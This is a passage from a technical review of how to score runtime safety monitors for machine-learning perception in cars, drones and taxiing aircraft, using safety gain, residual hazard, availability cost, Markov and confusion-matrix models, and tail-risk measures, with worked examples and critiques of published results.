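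Neither kind of risk depends on what happens to the other 30 per cent of inputs. If a program that sorts photographs refuses one, a person can label it in a few seconds. But a car that rejects its detector's output must still act, and both risk figures are the same whether it slows down gently or stops suddenly in front of a lorry.

### Scoring what happens next

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* scores the events that follow each output of the model. At every moment, the state of the machine and its surroundings gets a safety reward, which is low if, for example, a car is hitting a pedestrian, and a mission reward, which is high if the car is making progress. Adding up each reward from the next moment to the end of the test gives a safety return and a mission return.

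The tester compares these returns for the machine with the model alone, with the model and the monitor, and with perfect perception.

Safety gain = average of (safety return with the monitor − safety return without it)

Residual hazard = average of (safety return with perfect perception − safety return with the monitor)

Availability cost = average of (mission return without the monitor − mission return with it)

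In theory, each average runs over every situation in the operational design domain, weighted by how likely it is. In practice, the tester averages over a labelled data set or a set of simulations. When the tester adds the first two quantities, the safety return with the monitor cancels out:

Safety gain + residual hazard = average of (safety return with perfect perception − safety return without the monitor)

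The right-hand side is the hazard that the model's errors cause when there is no monitor. It does not depend on the monitor, so all monitors tested with the same model on the same data must have the same total.

Suppose a car makes 100 simulated trips, and a trip has a safety return of −1 if it ends in a collision and 0 otherwise. The car has no collisions with perfect perception and ten with the detector alone. The monitor prevents eight of the ten but causes two new collisions by stopping suddenly, which leaves four. The safety gain is 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06 and the residual hazard is 0.04, for a total of 0.10. If the monitor also cuts short 15 trips that the car would otherwise have completed, and a completed trip has a mission return of 1, the availability cost is 0.15.

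The safety gain is a net figure, so it is negative if a monitor causes more harm than it prevents. A monitor that prevented six collisions and caused none would also score 0.06, so a developer should report the number of collisions prevented and the number caused separately.

Residual hazard also leaves out some harm. If a pedestrian steps out too close for any car to stop, all three versions of the car hit the pedestrian and the differences between them are zero. The method assumes that the machine behaves as well as possible when its perception is perfect, so a residual hazard of zero does not rule out accidents caused by a poor planner or weak brakes.

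### Error rates as a special case

The ordinary error rates follow from these definitions if every error has the same cost. The tester gives an image a safety return of 0 if the model is wrong and the monitor stays silent, and 1 otherwise. The mission return is 0 if the model is right and the monitor raises an alarm, and 1 otherwise. Safety gain is then the share of all images on which the monitor catches an error, residual hazard is the share on which it misses one, and availability cost is the share on which it raises a false alarm. Dividing by the number of errors, or of correct answers, turns these shares into rates:

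Detection rate = safety gain / (safety gain + residual hazard)

False negative rate = residual hazard / (safety gain + residual hazard)

False positive rate = availability cost / (1 − safety gain − residual hazard)

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* includes a test of two monitors on small photographs, some of which the researchers had brightened or darkened. One monitor looked for unusual features with an auto-encoder, a separate network that learns to reproduce images. The other used features from inside the classifier it was monitoring. The last three rows of the table follow from the first three.

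| | Auto-encoder monitor | Classifier-feature monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Safety gain | 0.184 | 0.074 |
| Residual hazard | 0.140 | 0.251 |
| Availability cost | 0.304 | 0.154 |
| Detection rate | 57% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 43% | 77% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |

The second monitor rejected 23 per cent of both the wrong answers and the right ones. It did no better than rejecting 23 per cent of images at random, although its positive safety gain might suggest that it worked. The auto-encoder monitor did only somewhat better than chance.

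Treating every error as equally serious is a poor assumption for a car that reads road signs. Mistaking a stop sign for a 30 limit can send the car into crossing traffic, whereas mistaking a 30 limit for a 20 limit makes it drive slowly. The assumption is convenient because the tester needs only the labels and the model's answers.

### A braking monitor scored on errors and on accidents

The same researchers tested a monitor in the CARLA driving simulator. A car is driving along a city street when a pedestrian suddenly appears in front of it from between parked cars. The car brakes if its detector reports a pedestrian inside a danger zone ahead. The monitor checks whether the image has too little contrast, as in fog, and whether objects appear implausibly from one image to the next. If the monitor detects either problem, the car stops at once.

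The researchers ran this scene 53 times, for up to 220 time steps each, and disturbed the camera images with twelve kinds of fault, including smoke, sun flare and missing pixels. They scored the monitor first on the detector's errors and then on what happened to the car and the pedestrian.

| Scored on | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
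| Accidents and time spent driving | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The first score shows that the monitor caught 76 per cent of the images with an error and raised a false alarm on about 9 per cent of the others. The second shows that it prevented only half of the accidents and reduced the car's driving by 80 per cent. The gain and the residual hazard were both 0.075, which over 53 runs means that four accidents were prevented and four still happened.

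The safety result is worse because the first score counts every error equally, including errors that could not have affected the braking. Whether the car hits the pedestrian depends mostly on the few images captured after the pedestrian steps out. A monitor can catch most errors over a whole run and still miss the ones in those images.

Availability falls so far because one false alarm stops the car for the rest of the run. If false alarms occurred independently on 9 per cent of images, the first would come after about 11 images on average, and the car would be unavailable for the remaining 200 or so. The first score counts that alarm as one bad image out of 220.

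The monitor prevented four of the eight accidents. Even if these were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of accidents it prevents would run from 16 to 84 per cent. They are not a random sample, because the researchers chose the faults and put a pedestrian in front of the car in every run. The results show that the two ways of scoring can disagree, but they do not estimate how many accidents the monitor would prevent on real streets.

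### A drone that rejects a good landing site

For a drone making an emergency landing over a city, mission progress no longer matters, so the researchers measured only safety gain and residual hazard. A network labels each part of a camera image (road, building, tree, low vegetation and so on), and the drone ranks possible landing sites. The monitor re-examines each site at a higher resolution and rejects it if any part looks like a road, building or other forbidden surface. If no site passes, the drone switches off its motors and opens a parachute where it is.

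The test used 70 aerial images, each in its original form and with five kinds of disturbance, making 420 in all.

| Scored on | Safety gain | Residual hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Each candidate site | 0.805 | 0.195 |
| The site where the drone would land | 0.108 | 0.212 |

The monitor appears to remove about 80 per cent of the hazard when the tester scores candidate sites one by one, but only a third (0.108 out of 0.320) when the tester scores where the drone ends up. The first score leaves out false alarms because rejecting a safe site does not count as a safety failure, though it can leave the drone with a more dangerous landing. Suppose the network correctly picks a meadow, but the monitor wrongly rejects it, no other site passes, and the drone parachutes onto a road. The landing score falls from 1 (the best possible) to 0 (the worst), so the monitor's safety gain on that image is −1.

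An earlier study of the same drone system, by Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022), in *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*, shows that a stricter monitor can make landings less safe. The researchers compared the high-resolution check with a version that had two further checks. One rejected sites where the network hesitated between safe and dangerous labels, and the other ran the network ten times with random parts of it switched off. On images with shifted pixels, the results were:

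| Monitor | Unsafe sites rejected | Safe sites rejected | Safety gain | Extra time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-resolution check | 70% | 14% | 0.134 | 2.3 s |
| With both further checks | 82% | 27% | 0.053 | 42 s |

The stricter monitor had the better detection rate but less than half the safety gain. On images with altered brightness, however, adding only the check for hesitation raised the gain from 0.144 to 0.164. The scores leave out the extra time, although according to the study a slow choice can increase the risk of a collision or a loss of power.

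### Three monitors for runway detection

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses the three measures to compare monitors for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the operational design domain. The second looks for unfamiliar images by checking properties such as brightness and the amount of edge detail. The third checks whether activity inside the network falls within ranges recorded during correct detections.

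Each image was scored separately, and the network counted as wrong if it missed the runway or reported one in the wrong place. It was wrong on 20.2 per cent of 2,212 synthetic images. The last two columns of this table can be calculated from the others.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
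| Design domain | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% |
| Unfamiliar images | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% |
| Network activity | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% |

The three monitors provide similar safety gains, but only the third rejects wrong outputs much more often than correct ones. The other two do little better on these images than random rejection would, partly because they detect unsuitable conditions instead of wrong outputs.

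Dario and colleagues found that combining the monitors gave nearly the sum of their separate gains, and took this as evidence that the monitors complement each other. This evidence is weak, because three monitors that rejected images independently and at random, at the rates in the table, would together reject about 51 per cent of the wrong outputs, slightly more than the 48 per cent observed.

The researchers also added fog, blur, noise and other disturbances to the images. In medium fog, the monitor for unfamiliar images rejected 76 per cent of the wrong outputs, but it also rejected 79 per cent of the correct ones. It was detecting the fog, even though the network could often still find the runway.

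Availability cost can be misleading, as the results for the noisiest images show. This monitor rejected every image at both medium noise and the highest noise level, but its availability cost was 0.400 at medium noise and only 0.184 at the highest level. The cost was lower at the highest level because the network produced fewer correct outputs for the monitor to reject.

Dario and colleagues judge that the monitors reduce availability too much for use in a safety-critical system. They treated images as independent, so an availability cost of 0.311 means that the monitors needlessly reject 31 per cent of images. The share of landings the aircraft would have to abandon could be higher or lower.

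### Separating hazardous errors from harmless ones

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* keeps the simple scoring by image but changes which errors count. Its monitor learns readable rules that link weather, road type, time of day and image quality to the errors of a car's object detector. The rules are "fuzzy", so they can apply to a greater or lesser degree. The researchers scored the monitor on all missed objects and then only on hazardous misses, meaning missed cars in the zone ahead. They compared it with several other monitors, including a neural network and one that raised alarms at random.

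| Monitor | Errors that count | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | All | 0.202 | 0.194 | 0.236 |
| Neural network | All | 0.033 | 0.442 | 0.050 |
| Fuzzy | All | 0.018 | 0.397 | 0.014 |
| Random | Hazardous | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.431 |
| Neural network | Hazardous | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.769 |
| Fuzzy | Hazardous | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.032 |

The fuzzy monitor raised an alarm on 3.2 per cent of images. A little over half of those alarms coincided with a missed object, but none with a hazardous one. The monitor's safety gain was zero, meaning that it removed none of the hazard in this test, and it reduced availability slightly. The system would have been just as safe and slightly more available without it, although the paper concludes that the monitor can improve safety without reducing availability much.

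The researchers had already excluded the conditions in which the detector was unreliable, which left little hazard for any monitor to remove. The validation set had at most 2,626 images, so a residual hazard of 0.0050 corresponds to at most 13 images, which is too few to rank the monitors.

By the identity given earlier, safety gain plus residual hazard should also be the same for every monitor tested with one detector on one set of images. When all errors count, however, the sum is 0.396 for the random monitor, 0.415 for the fuzzy monitor and 0.475 for the neural network. Either the monitors were not all tested with the same detector and images, or some of the figures are wrong. An assessor can make this check on any published table that reports both measures, without access to the data.

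### Choosing the scores

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* describes two tasks for the tester: assembling test data that represent the operational design domain, and deciding how to calculate the safety and mission returns. The second can be broken into steps:

1. Specify what the machine does after an alarm, such as slowing down, stopping or changing course, and how long this takes.
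2. List the harmful outcomes from the hazard analysis and give each a safety score. Include any harm that the response to an alarm could cause.
3. Give a mission score to the useful work the machine is there to do, such as distance driven or deliveries completed.
4. Run every scenario from the same starting conditions with the model alone, with the monitor, and with perfect perception.
5. Calculate the three measures, then repeat the calculation with other defensible scores to see whether the conclusion changes.

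The example of the car that brakes for pedestrians shows how much the scores matter. In the invented test on 10,000 images, its monitor caught 6 of 10 missed pedestrians and 81 of 99 false detections, and raised 198 false alarms. The table gives totals over these images, on the assumption that an alarm removes all the hazard from an error.

| Scoring | Hazard without monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Share removed |
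|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every error counts 1 | 109 | 87 | 22 | 80% |
| A missed pedestrian counts 100, a false detection 1 | 1,099 | 681 | 418 | 62% |
| The same, and each needless slowdown counts 1 | 1,099 | 483 | 616 | 44% |

If a needless slowdown were more than 3.4 times (681 / 198) as dangerous as a missed pedestrian, the monitor would make the car less safe. The developer therefore needs some evidence of how the two dangers compare.

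These scores can involve debatable judgements. In their drone study, Guerin and colleagues gave trees a hazard score of 3 and people a score of 1, because a parachute would slow the drone and a tree may hide something more dangerous underneath. A city council might disagree, but because the scores are written down, it can identify the judgement it disputes.

The results apply only to the model and conditions tested. If the developer improves the detector, the same monitor has less hazard left to remove, so its safety gain will probably fall even though the car has become safer.

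The fourth step usually requires a simulator, because nobody can replay a moment on a real road with the monitor switched off. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) warns that simulations often differ significantly from the real world, where unexpected threats can arise. Recorded images are more realistic, but they allow only open-loop tests.

### When stopping is not safe

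The braking experiment assumes the car stops instantly. A real car at 36 km/h needs one second and 5 metres to stop, even when braking at 10 m/s². Some of the four accidents the monitor prevented might therefore still have happened with real brakes.

The experiment also leaves out injuries from needless stops, although such injuries made the shuttle's monitor do more harm than good in some cases. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) makes the same simplification and acknowledges that it is unrealistic. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) examines cars that brake hard when they lose contact with a remote driver. Simulations based on the gaps between vehicles in recorded traffic showed that rear-end collisions were possible, but the study does not estimate how often they would occur.

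A system can also respond to an alarm without stopping. *SafetyNet* (2021) describes a fallback layer that replaces a trained planner's path with a safer one when it detects that the path is unsafe. In simulation, the layer cut collisions by 95 per cent and uncomfortable braking by 92 per cent, but increased overly passive driving by 29.5 per cent. This reduced availability, but much less than ending the trip at every alarm did.

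A monitor that triggers emergency braking needs to be tested on plenty of ordinary driving. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) counts only collisions that braking could still avoid. When other road users crossed the car's path in simulation, the monitor braked for 26,276 of 34,663 avoidable collisions (76 per cent) and braked needlessly in 1.1 per cent of 71,497 harmless cases. When a vehicle ahead braked, the monitor missed 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions. But that second test included 18 harmless cases, and the monitor braked in four of them, so it provides very little evidence about needless braking.

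In some places, a vehicle cannot stop safely. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an automated car that needs a remote driver to guide it through roadworks. If the connection fails halfway, the car might hit a worker, or brake so hard that another vehicle runs into it. The paper proposes limiting the operational design domain to places where the vehicle can still bring itself to an acceptable stop. *Automated vehicles* (2026) similarly suggests that a car should avoid an area, even one it can drive in, if an emergency stop there would leave it in unacceptable danger.

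Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, build this requirement into the controller, which chooses each movement so that the system can still reach a safe fallback. In one simulation, a drone had to cross a busy road, with landing as its fallback. The drone slowed down before the road and crossed only once it had found a plan that would let it land on the far side if its vision failed. A drone that looked for a fallback only after its vision had failed came down on the road.

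They also simulated an aircraft that taxis using a camera and stops when a monitor detects that its vision has become unreliable. They calibrated the monitor on 100 runs in varied weather and tested it on 900 more from the same mix. With the allowed probability of failure set at 10 per cent, the aircraft never left the runway. The researchers calculated that more than 80 per cent of the runs in which the aircraft stopped would otherwise have ended in failure. The guarantee weakens if the weather in service differs from that in the calibration runs.

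## Calculating the chance that the whole system becomes unsafe

Safety gain compares a machine with and without its monitor, but it does not measure how likely the machine is to become unsafe. To calculate that, an engineer needs a model of how an error changes the machine's position, which affects the next image and therefore the next error. Researchers have built such models in at least three ways and have tried all three on an aircraft that uses a camera to steer itself along a runway or taxiway.

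A neural network in the aircraft uses each image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading, meaning its angle to the centreline. An ordinary controller turns these estimates into steering commands.

### Confidence that the aircraft is within 2 metres

Asaadi and colleagues wanted an assurance measure for the claim that the aircraft is less than 2 m from the centreline. The aircraft cannot observe its true position directly, so they inferred it with a dynamic Bayesian network. This is a set of variables, repeated at each time step, with probabilities that describe how some variables influence others. (Despite the name, it is not a neural network.)

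| Variable | Possible values | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| True distance from the centreline | Nine intervals, seven of them within 2 m | The unknown quantity |
| Estimated distance | Six intervals | Affects the steering, and so the next true distance |
| Estimated heading | Three intervals, with boundaries at −3° and 3° | Affects the steering in the same way |
| Camera image | Pixel values | Gives evidence of the present position |
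| Outlier flag | Yes or no | Shows whether to trust the image |

The true distance also depends on the true distance one step earlier, because an aircraft cannot jump sideways. The researchers learned the probabilities of these step-to-step changes from simulated taxiing. To interpret the images, they trained 280 decision trees, which together give each of the nine intervals a probability. The assurance measure is the total probability of the seven intervals within 2 m.

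Their earlier work, *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, found that unusual images could mislead the neural network, so they added the outlier flag. When the flag is on, the image no longer counts as good evidence of where the aircraft is.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the uncertainty carries over from one step to the next. Suppose the model places the aircraft within 2 m with 90 per cent confidence. An aircraft inside this limit has a 95 per cent chance of staying inside at the next step, and one outside has a 30 per cent chance of returning.

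Confidence one step later = 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 88.5%

A second step without new evidence lowers confidence to 87.5 per cent. A new image that is four times as likely from inside the limit as from outside raises confidence from 88.5 to 96.9 per cent. If the flag marks that image as an outlier, confidence stays at 88.5 per cent.

The real model forecasts six steps of 0.33 seconds, or about two seconds. The researchers based this period on the time the aircraft would take to leave the runway after crossing the 2 m limit. In one example, the model was about 95 per cent confident that the aircraft was within the limit. The researchers treated that claim as false once the probability of being outside reached 30 per cent. They set this threshold using engineering judgement about the danger of leaving the runway and the drawbacks of stopping too often.

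They then compared the model's verdicts with the true position in simulation. When assessing the neural network alone, they counted a violation as recognised if the network's distance estimate was beyond 2 m.

| Network trained in | Test conditions | Violations recognised: network alone | Violations recognised: Bayesian model | Safe moments recognised: network alone | Safe moments recognised: Bayesian model |
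|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 07:30 | 95% | 100% | 85% | 100% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 10:15 | 87% | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Overcast, 07:30 | 85% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| Clear mornings and afternoons | Overcast, 12:15 | 1% | 99% | 100% | 80% |
| Clear mornings and afternoons | Clear, 11:45 | 20% | 80% | 100% | 98% |

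The network that had never trained in cloudy conditions recognised almost no violations at 12:15, while the Bayesian model recognised nearly all of them. But the Bayesian model rejected one safe moment in five at 12:15, and it missed one violation in five in clear weather at 11:45. The researchers built the Bayesian model from about 37,000 images from the same collection of simulated environments as the neural networks' data, so the results provide little evidence about performance on a real runway.

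The tests also covered only the yes-or-no verdict at the 30 per cent threshold, so they do not show whether the aircraft is within 2 m at about 95 of every 100 moments when the model is "95 per cent confident" that it is. The 95 per cent figure also applies only to a single moment. If the model is 95 per cent confident at each of six moments, the chance that the aircraft is within 2 m at all six could be anywhere from 70 to 95 per cent, depending on how the moments are related.

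### Two networks with the same error rate

A Markov model follows a system through time as it moves among a few states. It assumes that the chance of moving to each next state depends only on the present one. The model can show why two components with the same error rate may not be equally safe.

In this invented example, an aircraft is near the centre of the runway, near the edge, or off the runway. Two networks each classify 500 images from the centre and 500 from the edge, and each misclassifies 50 of the 1,000. Network A misclassifies 45 at the centre (9 per cent) and 5 at the edge (1 per cent). Network B misclassifies 5 at the centre and 45 at the edge.

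In each step, a crosswind pushes a central aircraft to the edge with probability 10 per cent. A misreading at the centre does no harm. At the edge, a correct reading brings the aircraft back to the centre, but a misreading takes it off the runway. The rule for each step is therefore:

Off the runway now = off before + (at the edge before × misreading rate at the edge)

| Step | A: centre | A: edge | A: off | B: centre | B: edge | B: off |
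|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 0% | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 90.9% | 9% | 0.1% | 90.1% | 9% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 90.72% | 9.09% | 0.19% | 89.28% | 9.01% | 1.71% |

After three steps, the aircraft with network B is nine times as likely to have left the runway as the aircraft with network A. After 100 steps, the probabilities are 8.6 per cent with A and 56 per cent with B.

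The risk also depends on how the aircraft gets into the dangerous state. If there were no crosswind and only a misreading could send it to the edge, leaving the runway in two steps would take one misreading in each state. The probability would be 0.0009 with either network (0.09 × 0.01 for A and 0.01 × 0.09 for B). An assessor therefore needs both the error rate in each state and a model of how the machine moves between states.

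### Replacing the camera with a confusion matrix

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, built a model of this kind for TaxiNet, an experimental taxiing network from Boeing. Instead of simulating the camera and the network, they used a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the network reports each state when a given state is true. Dividing each count by the total for its true state gives a probability. For heading, their 11,108 test images give:

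| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (7,035 images) | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left (2,101 images) | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right (1,972 images) | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

The network gets 70 per cent of headings right overall, but is much more accurate when the aircraft points left than when it points right. In a second matrix, which covers five bands of position, the network classifies 84 per cent of images correctly at the centre, but only 25 per cent at the far left and 36 per cent at the far right. The researchers attribute its higher accuracy at the centre to training runs that mostly followed the centreline. Confusing "near left" with "far left" is harmless, because the controller issues the same command for both.

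The researchers combined the two matrices with simple rules for the controller and the aircraft's movement. They then used PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, which calculates the probability of reaching a chosen state without simulating individual runs. They used it to calculate the probability that the aircraft would leave the taxiway, by moving more than 8 m from the centreline, and the probability that it would turn more than 35 degrees from the centreline.

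The first two steering moves are short enough to work out by hand from the published probabilities. Suppose the aircraft starts at the centre, pointing straight ahead. It will wrongly turn right if the network reads the position as central and the heading as left, or if it reads the position as left and the heading as straight or left:

First wrong right turn = 0.842 × 0.304 + 0.010 × 0.979 = 26.6%

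The aircraft is now right of centre and pointing right. Another right turn would break the heading limit:

Second wrong right turn = 0.339 × 0.107 + 0.001 × 0.484 = 3.7%

The probability of both is 0.266 × 0.037, or about 0.98 per cent. For two left turns it is only 0.0005 per cent, because the network never classified a left heading as right in the test. Nearly all the danger in these two moves comes from one cell of the matrix, the 10.7 per cent of right headings that the network classifies as left.

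Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a runtime monitor that checks the network's internal activity against patterns linked to large errors. On the images that passed, about 82 per cent of the total, the share of wrong headings fell from 30 to 24 per cent, and the share of right headings read as left fell from 10.7 to 4.8 per cent. Repeating the hand calculation with the new probabilities gives a 0.43 per cent chance of a violation in these two moves, down from 0.98 per cent. The chance of a violation therefore fell by more than half, although the heading error rate fell by only a fifth. PRISM also calculated lower probabilities of violation with the monitor over longer periods.

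### The same detector at two speeds

The same method works for a car approaching a pedestrian. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) divides a road into cells and requires the car to stop in the cell just before a pedestrian. In its main example, the detector labels a pedestrian correctly with probability 10/15, as another object with probability 2/15, and as empty space with probability 3/15. The car can change its speed by only one unit per step.

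A car limited to one cell per step can stop in a single step, so one correct label at the last moment is enough and its chance of stopping in the right place is 67 per cent. A car that starts at ten cells per step has to slow down at every one of ten steps. "Pedestrian" and "other object" both make it slow down, so either will do for the first nine steps, but the last label must be "pedestrian":

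Chance of stopping = (12/15)⁹ × 10/15 = 0.0895

The car fails to stop correctly about 91 per cent of the time, although the paper prints the probability of stopping correctly as 0.895. The detector's confusion matrix is the same at both speeds, so it could not have shown the difference in how often the car stops correctly.

Badithela and colleagues also varied precision and recall. Higher recall with lower precision made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian but also more likely to stop when there was none, so no setting was best for both requirements.

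An ordinary confusion matrix counts every object separately, which can make the car look less safe than it is. Suppose five pedestrians are waiting together and the detector has a 90 per cent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. It finds all five only 59 per cent of the time but at least one 99.999 per cent of the time, and one may be enough to make the car stop. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis*, therefore record whether the detector has recognised that any pedestrian is present, and use a separate matrix for each range of distances. With a standard detector and the nuScenes driving data, these matrices gave less pessimistic results than an ordinary one.

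The model leaves out detections of unlabelled objects, on the grounds that these objects do not matter to the evaluation. It can therefore underestimate how often the car stops for a pedestrian who isn't there. It also assumes that the surroundings do not move and that the car locates objects exactly.

An earlier version of that work, *Evaluation Metrics for Object Detection for Autonomous Systems* (2022), found that the best choice of detector depends heavily on the planner and controller that use it. A good controller can also make up for a network's weaknesses. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) compared two taxiing networks. One had a small bias on one side of the centreline, and the other made large errors far out on the opposite side. Both steered the simulated aircraft satisfactorily because the controller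 was robust to these errors.

### Forecasting a violation three seconds ahead

A probability calculated before a mission cannot warn of a problem that develops during it. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, trained a monitor to forecast a safety metric, meaning a number that shows how close the system is to breaking a requirement. For an aircraft that must stay within 5 m of the centreline:

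Safety metric = true distance from the centreline − 5 m

A negative value of the metric is safe, and zero or more is a violation. The monitor uses recent values of the metric, the network's recent outputs, and conditions such as the time of day and cloud cover. It does not need access to the network's internals, which a company may not have if it bought the network from a supplier.

The monitor forecasts a range of possible values for each of the next three seconds, about the minimum time a person needs to react. An engineer then chooses how cautious to be. Suppose the middle forecast puts the aircraft 3.8 m from the centreline, for a metric of −1.2 m, but the 99.5 per cent quantile, the value the metric is forecast to stay below with probability 99.5 per cent, is +0.3 m. A monitor using the quantile would raise an alarm, but one using the middle forecast would not.

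Sharifi and colleagues tested four forecasting models on 1,996 simulated taxi runs and a much smaller set of simulated lane-keeping drives. The most accurate overall, a neural network called a Temporal Fusion Transformer, gave these results:

| Requirement | Forecast used | Violations predicted | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft within 5 m of the centreline | Middle | 98.5% | 99.3% |
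| Aircraft within 5 m of the centreline | 99.5% quantile | 100.0% | 92.4% |
| Aircraft heading within 5° | Middle | 61.8% | 80.4% |
| Aircraft heading within 5° | 99.5% quantile | 93.2% | 30.8% |
| Car within 5 m of the centreline | Middle | 62.7% | 88.0% |
| Car within 5 m of the centreline | 99.5% quantile | 98.5% | 60.5% |

The 100.0 per cent is rounded; the model missed an average of 17 violations. Each forecast took about 2 milliseconds, fast enough for the control systems the researchers considered. Forecasts 12 seconds ahead were less accurate.

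The result for the aircraft's position may be easier to achieve than it looks. In many runs, the aircraft followed an imaginary line more than 5 m from the real one. An aircraft that has been out of bounds for several seconds will probably still be out of bounds three seconds later, so this forecast is easy to make and comes too late to prevent the violation. The model was also trained on the earlier parts of the runs and tested on the later parts of the same runs. A stricter test would use new runs and count only forecasts made while the aircraft was still within the limit.

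Violations were common in these data. For position, 52 per cent of the taxi runs had at least one violation in the test part. If violations were 100 times rarer but the monitor's error rates stayed the same, the percentage of alarms that were correct at the cautious setting would fall from 92 to about 11. The monitor also needs recent values of the true distance from the centreline. A simulator provides these exactly, but a real aircraft would need another sensor, such as accurate satellite positioning, and errors in that sensor would affect the forecasts.

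### Probability, average harm and the worst cases

The probability of a violation is a natural measure of risk when any violation is unacceptable, as when an aircraft must not leave the runway. But it gives a slow roll onto the grass the same weight as a high-speed crash. Expected harm, the average harm per mission, accounts for severity, but it can be low even if a few missions end in disaster.

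A tail measure describes only the worst outcomes. The 99 per cent quantile of harm, also called value at risk, is the level that harm stays at or below in 99 per cent of missions. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at 99 per cent is the average harm in the worst 1 per cent of missions. Unlike the quantile, it depends on how much harm those missions cause.

In this invented example, two taxiing systems each complete 10,000 missions. System A leaves the runway 200 times at low speed, causing €1,000 of damage each time. System B leaves it 50 times at higher speed, causing €8,000 of damage each time.

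| Measure | System A | System B | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of leaving the runway | 2% | 0.5% | B |
| Expected damage per mission | €20 | €40 | A |
| 99% quantile of damage | €1,000 | €0 | B |
| 99% CVaR | €1,000 | €4,000 | A |

The quantile for B is zero because more than 99 per cent of its missions cause no damage. A developer who chose the measure after seeing this table could make either system look better, so the developer should specify the measure in the safety case before testing and explain why it suits the decision.

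The 99 per cent CVaR adds no information to the expected harm when fewer than 1 per cent of missions cause harm. The worst 1 per cent then includes every harmful mission, so the CVaR is 100 times the expected harm. For B, this is €40 × 100 = €4,000, as shown in the table. To learn about the worst accidents of a system that has one accident in a million missions, an engineer would have to calculate CVaR over less than the worst millionth of missions, which would require a great many simulated accidents.

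All these measures also need to be given for a specific period. The 0.98 per cent for TaxiNet covers two steering moves, so comparing it with a probability per flight requires modelling the rest of the taxi run.

### Checking the assumptions

Repeated rejections by the monitor, like repeated misses of a pedestrian, are far more likely when they share a cause. In Păsăreanu and colleagues' model, the aircraft takes another picture when the monitor rejects one, and stops after a set number of rejections in a row. The chance of three in a row is 0.6 per cent if rejections are independent, but could be close to 17.9 per cent if low sun spoils all three pictures. An engineer can allow for this by adding low sun to the model's state, with its own confusion matrix and a probability that it lasts until the next step.

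The TaxiNet model has only five positions and three headings, so a slight misreading can have the same effect as a serious one. Starting from a perfect position, the modelled aircraft has a 39 per cent chance of turning away from the centreline on its first move, whereas a real controller might respond to a small error with a barely noticeable correction. The calculated risk of 0.98 per cent could therefore be much too high for a real aircraft. Repeating the calculation with narrower bands would show how much the result depends on their width, but each band would contain fewer images, and the far-left band already has only 398.

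The network misread none of 2,101 left headings as right, so the model gives that error a probability of zero. But if the true error rate were 0.14 per cent, a test of that size would still record no such errors about 5 per cent of the time. Using 0.14 per cent in the model makes the calculated probability of a second wrong left turn about 20 times as high. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the probability of a violation, but left out transitions that had not appeared in the data. They also could not compute the intervals within two hours for settings above four time steps, whereas PRISM calculated a single probability for 30 steps in under a tenth of a second.

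The studies of assurance measures and forecasting relied on simulators, as did the closed-loop tests by Schreier and colleagues and Liao and colleagues, so their results depend on how realistic those simulators were. A developer can check part of a simulator by building one confusion matrix from its images and another from real images of the same taxiway, then comparing the probability of a violation calculated from each. For TaxiNet, the cell for right headings read as left is the most important to check, because if it were 50% larger, the two-move probability would also rise by about 50%.

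Probabilities from a confusion matrix also apply only if the mix of conditions in service is the same as in the test images. If there is more cloud or glare in service, the probabilities have to change to match the operational profile.

### Simulating accidents that almost never happen

When a system is too complex for a model checker, an engineer can run a simulation many times and count the violations. This takes a very large number of runs if violations are rare. To estimate a probability p to within about 10 per cent (one standard error), the engineer needs about 100/p runs, enough to produce about 100 violations. For a probability of 1 in 100,000, that is 10 million runs. The taxi runs in He and Schumann's study took about three minutes each, so 10 million would occupy one simulator for about 57 years.

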